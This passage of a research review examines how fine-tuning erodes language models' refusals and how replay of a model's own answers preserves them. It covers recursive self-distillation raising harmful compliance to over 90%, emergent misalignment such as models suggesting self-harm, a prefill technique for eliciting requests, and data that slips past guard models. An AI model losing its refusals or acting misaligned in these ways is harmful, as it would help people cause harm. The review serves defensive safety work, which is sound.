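In the loop that Shumailov and colleagues studied, synthetic data replaced the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models did not collapse when synthetic data accumulated alongside the original data instead. Even with accumulation, however, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that the final model can be worse than one trained only on real data.

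For a third-party fine-tuner, the first reference model's answers are the closest thing to the original alignment data. Keeping the first replay set and adding later ones to it should therefore limit collapse. Generating every set with the first model is simpler and keeps later models' outputs out of the replay data. The first model can also generate new answers indefinitely.

Researchers still disagree about how serious collapse is. Xie and Hu say that it can appear within a few generations and is generally considered irreversible, and *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from generalising better. A training set that is one-tenth replay far exceeds that share, but the proof concerns models that learn about the world from their data, whereas replay only has to preserve what a model already does. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* warns that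 researchers use the term for at least four things: unlimited growth in error, collapse to a few outputs, collapse to uniformity, and the amplification of artefacts from earlier models.

Some of the fastest collapse comes from reusing a random seed across requests. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) retrained StableLM-2-1.6B, a small base model, for three generations on 2,100 of its own texts at a time. The share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in one run, but only to about 0.95 in another. The runs differed in one line of code, which set the random seed. When all the requests in a batch share a seed, vLLM, a program for running language models, gives them the same random draws, so unrelated texts tend to get the same words at the same positions. Training makes those words more probable, and reusing the seed favours them again in the next generation. With a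 separate seed for each request, all seven models that had collapsed under the reused seed kept a score of at least 0.98.

Anyone generating replay answers with vLLM should therefore give each request its own seed, even for a single round. Before any retraining, 6% to 9% of the texts from five of the models opened with the same three words as another text when requests shared a seed, compared with at most 0.3% with separate seeds. Even with separate seeds, five of the eight models drifted slowly over repeated retraining, and the other three became incoherent within three generations, although their diversity scores stayed high. These were base models training only on their own text, so a chat model that also trains on real task data may well degrade less.

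### Safe answers can produce an unsafe model

A model can also stay fluent while it loses its refusals. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) showed this in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* by training models on their own answers, which were safe at the start. As in OPSA, a student learned to match the token probabilities of a teacher, a copy of the same model that saw extra text. OPSA's teacher stays frozen, but in recursive self-distillation the updated student becomes the next teacher.

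Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran their main experiments on two chat models, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B, using 20 harmful prompts on subjects such as weapons, theft and hacking. Both models initially refused each prompt or gave an answer that the researchers counted as safe. Phi-4 often changed the subject, such as by answering a question about stealing with advice on preventing theft. The extra text was a short cue, either "Excellent" or "I like Owls". Neither cue is a request to comply, and adding either one to the input did not make the original models comply more often. The researchers updated the model after every answer, so each pass through the prompts contained 20 rounds.

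They measured compliance on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests that doesn't include the training prompts. When the teacher wrote the answers with "Excellent" in its context, Phi-4's compliance rose from 26% to 94% in four passes and Qwen's from 31% to 97% in six. The effect was weaker when the student wrote the answers and the teacher only supplied target probabilities. "Excellent" then raised compliance to between 47% and 57% after 30 to 50 passes, though "I like Owls" brought Qwen to 73%. A second test, StrongREJECT, gave similar results. Scores on GSM8K and IFEval didn't fall, so a company that checked only general abilities would have missed the change.

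These figures come from the pass in each run with the highest harmfulness on a separate set of questions, after the researchers excluded models that had begun to write nonsense. The cue "Do not help with my request" lowered compliance or left it about the same, so whether recursion weakens refusals depends on the cue the teacher sees.

In a more realistic version, the extra text came from two users simulated by Qwen3 8B, an enthusiastic learner and one who cared about practical usefulness. Both had instructions to accept refusals and at first praised them. Qwen3 14B's compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64% when the teacher wrote the answers and 55% when the student did. In the second case, the users had to praise whatever the model wrote, including any later unsafe answers, so they may have reinforced the problem once it began.

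Random harmless prompts didn't cause misalignment on their own, but mixing them with harmful prompts didn't reliably prevent it. The table shows the percentage compliance on SORRY-Bench after training on 20 prompts with the cue "Excellent".

| Harmful share of prompts | Qwen3, teacher writes | Qwen3, student writes | Phi-4, teacher writes | Phi-4, student writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 31.1 | 31.1 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
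| 75% | 88.3 | 48.6 | 99.3 | 79.3 |
| 50% | 83.6 | 48.1 | 93.5 | 98.3 |
| 25% | 71.7 | 14.0 | 89.6 | 74.9 |

The paper describes these increases as smaller than those from harmful prompts alone. This is roughly true for Qwen, but when the student wrote the answers, Phi-4 reached 98.3% compliance with an equal mixture of harmful and harmless prompts and no more than 57% with only harmful ones. The learning rates differed, so the comparison can't show how much the harmless prompts contributed. Training only on harmless prompts that the researchers had deliberately selected raised compliance to between 53% and 83%.

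The effect also grew with model size. Compliance fell in the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 but rose by 64 points in the 32-billion-parameter version. It had risen by 66 points in the 14-billion-parameter version in the main experiment, so the trend probably levels off as compliance nears 100%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that larger models are more vulnerable because extra text in the input shifts their probabilities more.

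### Why the teacher's updates matter

In the test most relevant to replay, the original Qwen or Phi-4 remained the teacher throughout, and compliance didn't rise. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 20 safe answers lowered it slightly. The initial answers were therefore not harmful by themselves, and the damage appeared only when the teacher changed along with the student.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose that the cue slightly shifts the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens, and that recursion amplifies the shift. Suppose a cue multiplies the odds of compliance by 1.2. With a frozen teacher, a model's compliance rate would rise from 1% to 1.2% and stay there. If each student matched its teacher exactly and then replaced it, the rate would reach about 28% after 20 rounds and 94% after 40.

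The trained models differed from the originals mostly in the first few tokens, as expected under this explanation. But the cues didn't raise compliance when given to the original models, so simple accumulation would have left the models unchanged or made them safer. The early rounds must have changed something else, perhaps the tone of the opening words, that later made compliance more likely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis and leave a fuller investigation to later work.

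They don't report a recursive run without a cue. With their loss, such a run should leave the model unchanged, because the teacher and student would be the same model with the same input.

Plain replay normally has no cue either, and its reference model stays frozen during training. But the model also trains on a new task, which pushes it in a particular direction. If the latest model wrote each new replay set, that task could act as the cue by shifting the model a little before it writes the next set. The analogy is plausible but untested, and a company is unlikely to run anywhere near the 80 to 120 rounds that produced the highest figures.

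Response revision is a closer match because it uses a cue. Its instruction to refuse resembles "Do not help with my request", so repeating the process with each new model would more likely build up refusals than compliance. These could include refusals of harmless requests, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't measure.

Refusals can decline without a cue when a model trains itself on something new. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), Qwen, Gemma and Llama chat models went through 500 steps of self-improvement under two methods. Their refusal rates fell from 96–99% to about 70–75%, with most of the loss in the first 200 steps. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a coding model that wrote and solved its own problems had a final safe rate of 63.5%. Fine-tuning the initial model on the correct solutions from that process gave a lower rate, 52.25%. Self-generated data that teaches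 a new skill can evidently do this damage without a chain of updated teachers. Replay answers from the first model carry less of this risk because they are meant to teach nothing new.

### Frozen, moving and refreshed teachers

*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of updating a teacher. It measures only capabilities, but its results show some advantages and disadvantages of a frozen source. In the paper's method, the model attempts a problem, and a copy of the model that has seen a correct solution acts as the teacher, supplying target probabilities for every token of the attempt. The table gives average scores on five tests after training Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, on maths.

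| Teacher's weights | Average score |
|---|---|
| (Before training) | 67.43 |
| Frozen | 71.88 |
| Replaced by the student's every 10 steps | 72.94 |
| Moved 5% towards the student's at every step | 65.34 |
| Moved 40% towards the student's every 10 steps | 71.84 |

Moving 5% at every step covers about 40% of the distance in ten steps, since $1-0.95^{10}\approx0.40$. The last two teachers therefore updated at about the same overall rate, but the one that stayed fixed between updates did far better. Wang and colleagues conclude that teachers should be fresh and stable. The frozen teacher's targets gradually went out of date, which may explain why it scored 1.06 points lower than the one replaced every ten steps. The best rate of continuous updating also depended on the task. For tool use, the frozen teacher beat all four moving ones.

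Training the model on four subjects in succession made the differences much larger. This table gives averages over ten tests, with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method, for comparison.

| Method | Before | After maths | After science | After tool use | After coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen teacher | 61.60 | 64.26 | 66.97 | 59.00 | 52.55 |
| Teacher moved 5% per step | 61.60 | 60.64 | 55.31 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
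| GRPO | 61.60 | 64.47 | 66.89 | 69.12 | 69.90 |

With the moving teacher, the model collapsed during the third stage and endlessly repeated the LaTeX command for boxing a final answer. The maths and science prompts had asked for that command, but the tool-use prompts required a different format. Wang and colleagues describe a loop in which the student writes the command, the teacher (which derives from the student) gives it a high probability, and the next update makes it even more likely. When coding came third instead, the model kept most of its other abilities, but its tool-use scores fell almost to zero. Leaving a random 75% of tokens out of the loss raised the average after the third stage from 0.05 to 23.51, still very poor.

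The frozen teacher prevented this collapse, but the model still finished about nine points below its starting score, and its accuracy on one tool-use test fell from 48.90 to 9.93. Wang and colleagues don't say whether the teacher kept the original weights through all four stages or took new ones at the start of each. Either way, it supervised only the current subject, so the model never rehearsed the earlier ones as it would with a replay set.

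Results with a frozen teacher also varied a lot between models. OLMo-3-7B-Think lost less than half a point over the same four stages, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 51.61 to 11.63 in only three. GRPO improved Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average after every stage, but it ran at a tenth of the learning rate, so smaller training steps may explain some of its advantage.

### When the original model is out of date

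For preserving alignment, the first checkpoint is the better default source of replay data. It passes on its own faults, but a new model's faults can't enter the next replay set, and the company can test one reference model once and use it for every update. The frozen-teacher result from Abdel Sadek and colleagues is the most direct evidence for this choice, though their training differed from replay.

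The drawback is that the first checkpoint's answers don't reflect changes the company later made on purpose. If a hospital supplier has taught a model to answer pharmacists' dosage questions, which the original refused, replaying the original's responses would push the model back towards refusing. Replay could also undo a safety fix. If the company had trained the model to refuse a kind of request that the original answered, the next replay set would include the original's compliant answers.

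The company can avoid much of this because it has its own data for whatever it taught the model. It can replay those examples and leave conflicting prompts out of the set that the original model answers. To find the conflicts, it could run both models on the same prompts and have people sort the disagreements into deliberate changes and drift.

After many deliberate changes, it may be easier to adopt a recent version as the new reference model. Replacing a teacher every ten steps worked well in maths training, which suggests that occasional replacement can work, but that training involved no refusals. Later replay will also preserve any drift the new reference model has picked up. The company should therefore adopt new reference models rarely and test each candidate against the first checkpoint, not just its predecessor.

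## Can a third-party fine-tuner use this in practice?

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can use the whole method at little cost. A customer of a fine-tuning service can at best add replay examples to the file they upload, and the company may reject a file full of harmful requests even if every answer is a refusal. For both, the direct evidence for self-generated safety replay comes from experiments with harmless task data. Harmful examples in the task data are a harder problem, and the experiments on them used other kinds of replay.

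### Working with the weights

Access to the weights matters for generating prompts the way GR-SAP does. Fang and colleagues write a user turn telling the model that it refused a request on a named topic and asking it to repeat the request. They then start the model's reply with "Sure, the specific request is" and an opening quotation mark, and let the model continue. They also have to delete any end-of-turn marker the software adds, or the model would treat the reply as finished. Anyone running the model on their own machine can do this, but someone using a hosted model can't if the provider accepts only complete messages.

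Generating the replay set takes little computing time. GR-SAP generated thousands of examples in 13 minutes on one H100, though from models with only seven or eight billion parameters. Larger models would take longer, and so would reasoning models, because they write much more before answering. The fine-tuner can reuse the replay set for later tasks, and each of Fang and colleagues' training runs used only about 717 to 1,024 examples from it.

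The large surplus of answers is useful for finding mistakes to correct. If 5% of a model's answers are unsafe, a fine-tuner needs about 7,200 answers to fill half of a 717-example replay set with unsafe answers rewritten as refusals. A fine-tuner who only wants to copy the model's behaviour would probably need only one or two thousand. Adding replay to the full task data at a ratio of 0.1 makes the training set 11% larger. Testing the model and reading some of its answers will probably take more of a fine-tuner's time than any of these steps.

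### Working through a fine-tuning service

Fewer companies now offer this route. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026. Since 2 July, only customers that have used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can start new fine-tuning jobs, and they lose that option on 6 January 2027. According to Tessl (2026), a software vendor, Google still offers managed fine-tuning of Gemini through Vertex AI, and Amazon Bedrock offers it for Anthropic's Claude.

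According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for the remaining customers, they can upload example conversations and set the number of passes through the data, the batch size and a learning-rate multiplier. The guide describes no way to add a KL penalty or weight replay examples differently, so replay examples would be ordinary entries in the uploaded file. This is a fairly mild limitation if the same model wrote the answers, because next-token loss and KL divergence then agree on average. Customers can collect those answers by sending the model ordinary requests before training. They would have to write or borrow the prompts, since companies normally control the chat template.

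Moderation could be a bigger obstacle. Microsoft's Azure documentation describes a scan of the training data that makes a job fail if it finds harmful content above a set severity. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025), a customer reports that a job failed because of violent content, although the classifier they were training needed those examples. Their organisation already had approval to change the content filters on deployed models, but the training check still blocked the job.

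OpenAI's customers describe similar problems on its user forum. According to an error message reproduced in *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, the file either contained too many examples that violated OpenAI's policies or tried to create outputs that would violate them. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a user says the checks make it "effectively impossible" to train on moderation examples. *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* describes a job that failed even though OpenAI's public moderation tool had flagged almost nothing in the file.

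These are individual complaints, and several concern other kinds of data, such as political tweets, so they don't show what would happen to harmful requests paired with refusals. They are still a good reason to try a small file first and, if it fails, to ask the provider.

The provider may also test the finished model. Microsoft says it tests fine-tuned models for harmful responses before customers can deploy them. A user in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* reports that a version of GPT-4.1 mini failed OpenAI's tests after training on a dataset that had previously passed. Replay could help a model pass such tests by preserving its refusals, though this is a guess.

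Customers of a fine-tuning service also can't keep the first checkpoint indefinitely. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, along with customers' fine-tuned versions of them. Customers can save the old model's answers, but these wouldn't be the replacement model's own outputs, so it would be better to collect new answers from the replacement.

### Permission to train on a model's outputs

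The licence for a model's weights, or a service's terms, may restrict how a fine-tuner can use the model's outputs, including as replay data, and these rules can change from one version to the next. Self-generated replay is the simplest case because it involves only one model and one set of terms. Even then, if the terms forbid using outputs to train "other" models, whether a fine-tuned copy counts as another model depends on their wording.

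If the prompts come from another company's model, that company's terms apply too. A restriction on outputs would presumably cover prompts as well as answers, so keeping only the prompts wouldn't necessarily avoid it. OpenAI's guide recommends training GPT-4.1 mini on answers from a large model such as GPT-4.1, but that advice is for customers training OpenAI's models on OpenAI's platform and doesn't give permission to train another company's model on those answers.

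A fine-tuner should record which model and version generated each prompt and answer, and save the terms that applied at the time. If a licence turns out to be a problem, they can remove the affected examples and keep the rest.

### A procedure for someone with the weights

No single experiment has tested all of these steps together.

1. Save an exact copy of the downloaded weights, together with the tokenizer, the chat template and any system prompt. Sampling the replay answers and comparing the model before and after training both depend on this copy.

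2. Measure the harmful score and over-refusal before training, and keep the test prompts out of the replay set. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results show why both measures are necessary, since replay sometimes improved one and worsened the other. The number of prompts matters too. With 500 harmful prompts and a harmful score near 5%, the difference between two independent measurements has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so a rise from 5% to 7% could be chance. With 2,000 prompts it is about 0.7 points.

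3. Generate harmful requests by topic, and add harmless requests that resemble them. Fang and colleagues tested the first part on four models. The second part rests on related experiments in which harmless lookalikes reduced over-refusal without eliminating it. Adding topics specific to the product is a sensible precaution that nobody seems to have tested.

4. Have the saved copy answer every prompt at a temperature of 1, with a separate random seed for each request. Liu and Han's experiments support the separate seeds, while the case for the temperature is mathematical.

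5. Run a guard model on the answers, read a sample of those it flags, and replace only the ones that really should have been refusals. Replacing unsafe answers has experimental support, but reading them first is an inference from the errors that guard models are known to make.

6. Make replay about a tenth of the training examples. Fang and colleagues' experiments support this share only at a low learning rate.

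7. Repeat the tests from step 2, and grade the answers from before and after training with a second guard model that played no part in building the replay set. If the two guard models disagree about whether training made the model less safe, someone should read the answers.

8. Keep the first checkpoint and use it to write replay answers for later updates. The support for this is indirect, because it comes from self-distillation with frozen and changing teachers.

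If the harmful score has still risen at step 7, the fine-tuner can use the answers that changed to identify which kinds of request need more replay examples. If over-refusal has risen, adding harmless prompts is the better first remedy. Both suggestions are inferences. A fine-tuner who uses the test results this way needs new prompts for the final test.

### When the task data contains harmful examples

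A company might unknowingly fine-tune on harmful examples, for instance if its data includes customer conversations that nobody has read in full. Training on those examples directly teaches the model to do what its alignment training taught it to refuse.

Alssum and colleagues tested this with the copy of Llama-2-7B that they had aligned on WildJailbreak. They fine-tuned it on maths problems, on labelling film reviews as positive or negative (SST2), or on Python code, each time replacing a tenth of the task data with harmful examples from BeaverTails. The methods that replay safety data used WildJailbreak examples equal to 5% of the task data, so harmful examples outnumbered safety examples two to one.

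The harmful score below is averaged over three sets of harmful prompts, with Llama-Guard-3-8B as the judge. Over-refusal is averaged over three sets of harmless prompts, and Alssum and colleagues measured it for only some of the methods.

| Method | Harmful score: maths | Reviews | Code | Over-refusal: maths | Reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.7 | 78.3 | 86.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
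| Mixing in safety examples (SafeInstr) | 5.8 | 6.4 | 7.2 | – | – | – |
| Replay with logit matching | 2.3 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 14.4 | 8.9 | 16.1 |
| Lisa, which also trains on safety examples | 1.8 | 6.6 | 1.2 | 18.0 | 8.5 | 23.5 |
| Blocking updates that conflict with safety examples (A-GEM) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 6.8 | – | – | – |
| Keeping activations steady on the task data | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

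Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless film reviews left the harmful score at 6.2, compared with 78.3 when a tenth of the examples, a few hundred, were harmful. All three methods that trained on safety examples prevented most of that increase. Logit matching kept the harmful score at 4.8 even when 30% of the maths data was harmful, compared with 84.8 for ordinary fine-tuning. It also worked on Mistral-7B, which scored 7.1 with it and 83.7 without, and on Gemma-2B, which scored 4.0 with it and 78.8 without. It lowered Llama-2's accuracy on the new tasks by less than two points.

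The over-refusal figures are harder to interpret. Alssum and colleagues suggest that extra safety data makes a model more sensitive to anything that looks harmful, but they don't report how often the aligned model refused harmless prompts before fine-tuning. Logit matching should preserve any existing tendency to over-refuse, so some of the 14.4% could come from the original model.

The three harmful scores in the last row look suspiciously good. They match, to one decimal place, those reported for the same method on entirely harmless data, so one set may be a copying error. Even if the scores are correct, the method failed when a fifth of the maths data was harmful.

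These results are probably optimistic for a third-party fine-tuner, who can't replay the data that aligned the model.

### A model's own answers against harmful data

The closest test of self-generated replay against harmful task data is in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026), which compares several ways to prevent emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. For example, a model trained to write insecure code might suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday question.

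The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on code with hidden security flaws, or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. Each training set had 5,400 examples. Three of the methods added about 270 harmless conversations, equal to 5% of the training set. One used randomly chosen prompts and answers from a public dataset, WildGuardMix. Another used prompts from the same dataset but had the original aligned model write new answers, so its answers were self-generated replay.

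The third method chose answers that a misaligned model would find surprising and an aligned one would not. Kaczér and colleagues measured the average next-token loss of each answer under the aligned model, $L_{\text{aligned}}$, and under models they had deliberately misaligned with other datasets, $L_{\text{mis}}$. They ranked the examples by

$$s=\frac{L_{\text{mis}}-L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}}+\varepsilon}$$

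where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that stops answers with an unusually low loss from dominating the ranking. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, an answer with losses of 1.2 and 0.6 scores 1.0, while one with losses of 2.6 and 2.0 scores only 0.3. Many of the top examples were refusals. These made the trained model's answers to general questions less coherent, so the researchers removed them with a keyword filter.

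The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions unrelated to the training data. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, and each figure comes from one run.

| Training data | No defence | KL penalty on the task data | Random public answers | The original model's answers | Answers chosen by loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.01 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Legal advice | 25.29 | 2.21 | 2.33 | 1.33 | 0.79 |
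| Medical advice | 19.75 | 1.58 | 4.42 | 4.92 | 1.48 |
| Security advice | 26.25 | 2.04 | 1.38 | 0.63 | 1.26 |

The original model's answers prevented most of the misalignment. They did better than the public answers on two datasets and slightly worse on the other two, but led to fewer incoherent answers on all four. Choosing examples by the loss gap worked best overall, though it requires training several misaligned models first. This extra training makes sense for a company running thousands of fine-tuning jobs, but is much harder to justify for a single job.

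None of these methods was meant to stop the model from learning the bad behaviour in the fine-tuning data. On held-out medical questions, 51.73% of answers were misaligned without a defence and 52.23% with the original model's answers mixed into the training data. Kaczér and colleagues count this as an advantage, because they want a defence that doesn't interfere with the customer's task. But it would be a serious failure for a hospital supplier that didn't know its data contained bad advice, and a general safety test could easily miss it.

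The KL penalty reduced the bad medical advice to 35.77%, but it can also block legitimate learning. In one test, the model had to learn new meanings for arithmetic symbols. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the versions with changed meanings, and adding random public answers did about as well. With the penalty, accuracy was between 0% and 1%. The penalty caused no such problem on questions in Faroese, so it seems to block learning when the new task contradicts what the model already does.

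Kaczér and colleagues didn't measure refusals of harmful requests, and their added prompts were all harmless. A fine-tuner worried about harmful task data should probably replay both ordinary conversations and refusals, but no experiment here has tested self-generated versions of both together.

### Filtering the task data first

Replay can't remove bad behaviour that the task data teaches, so it makes sense to look for harmful examples before training. A guard model may catch the obvious ones. According to *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), guard models usually miss examples that look harmless but still weaken refusals.

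DataShield uses the model's internal activations to find such examples. It compares the average activations for compliant and refusing answers to the same harmful requests, which gives a direction associated with compliance. It then estimates how far each training example would push the model in that direction, so the fine-tuner can drop the highest-scoring ones. In the paper's analysis of Llama-3-8B, the fine-tuned model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but had become more inclined to comply. Open-ended questions with long answers were especially likely to weaken the model's safety.

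In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) instead compare the weight changes each example would cause with those caused by unsafe answers. They scored Tulu 3, a public set of about 939,000 instruction examples, and removed the 20% most similar to unsafe answers. Training on the rest reduced the success rate of one type of attack by up to 22% and largely preserved the models' abilities. Scoring the whole set took about an hour on eight H100s, so a few thousand examples should take very little time.

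Both methods need the weights, and they suit broad datasets better than narrow ones. The removed examples included many arithmetic word problems, which is roughly what GSM8K consists of. Someone training a model on school maths can't remove such problems, so they still need replay. For a mixed set of customer conversations, filtering first and then adding replay seems better.

Detecting subtly bad examples is less reliable. Reddy and colleagues compared insecure code with matching secure code, using models that had already become misaligned from training on the insecure code. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model, but only 60.4% for a Qwen model. Guessing would give 50%. A company that depends on the accuracy of its medical or legal data still needs someone qualified to check it.

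### Fine-tuners who want the refusals gone

Replay protects against accidental damage. Anyone who has the weights and wants a model without refusals can leave out the replay data or train only on harmful examples. A developer that releases weights therefore can't rely on replay to preserve its safeguards. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can at least partly rely on it, because the company controls what goes into every training run.
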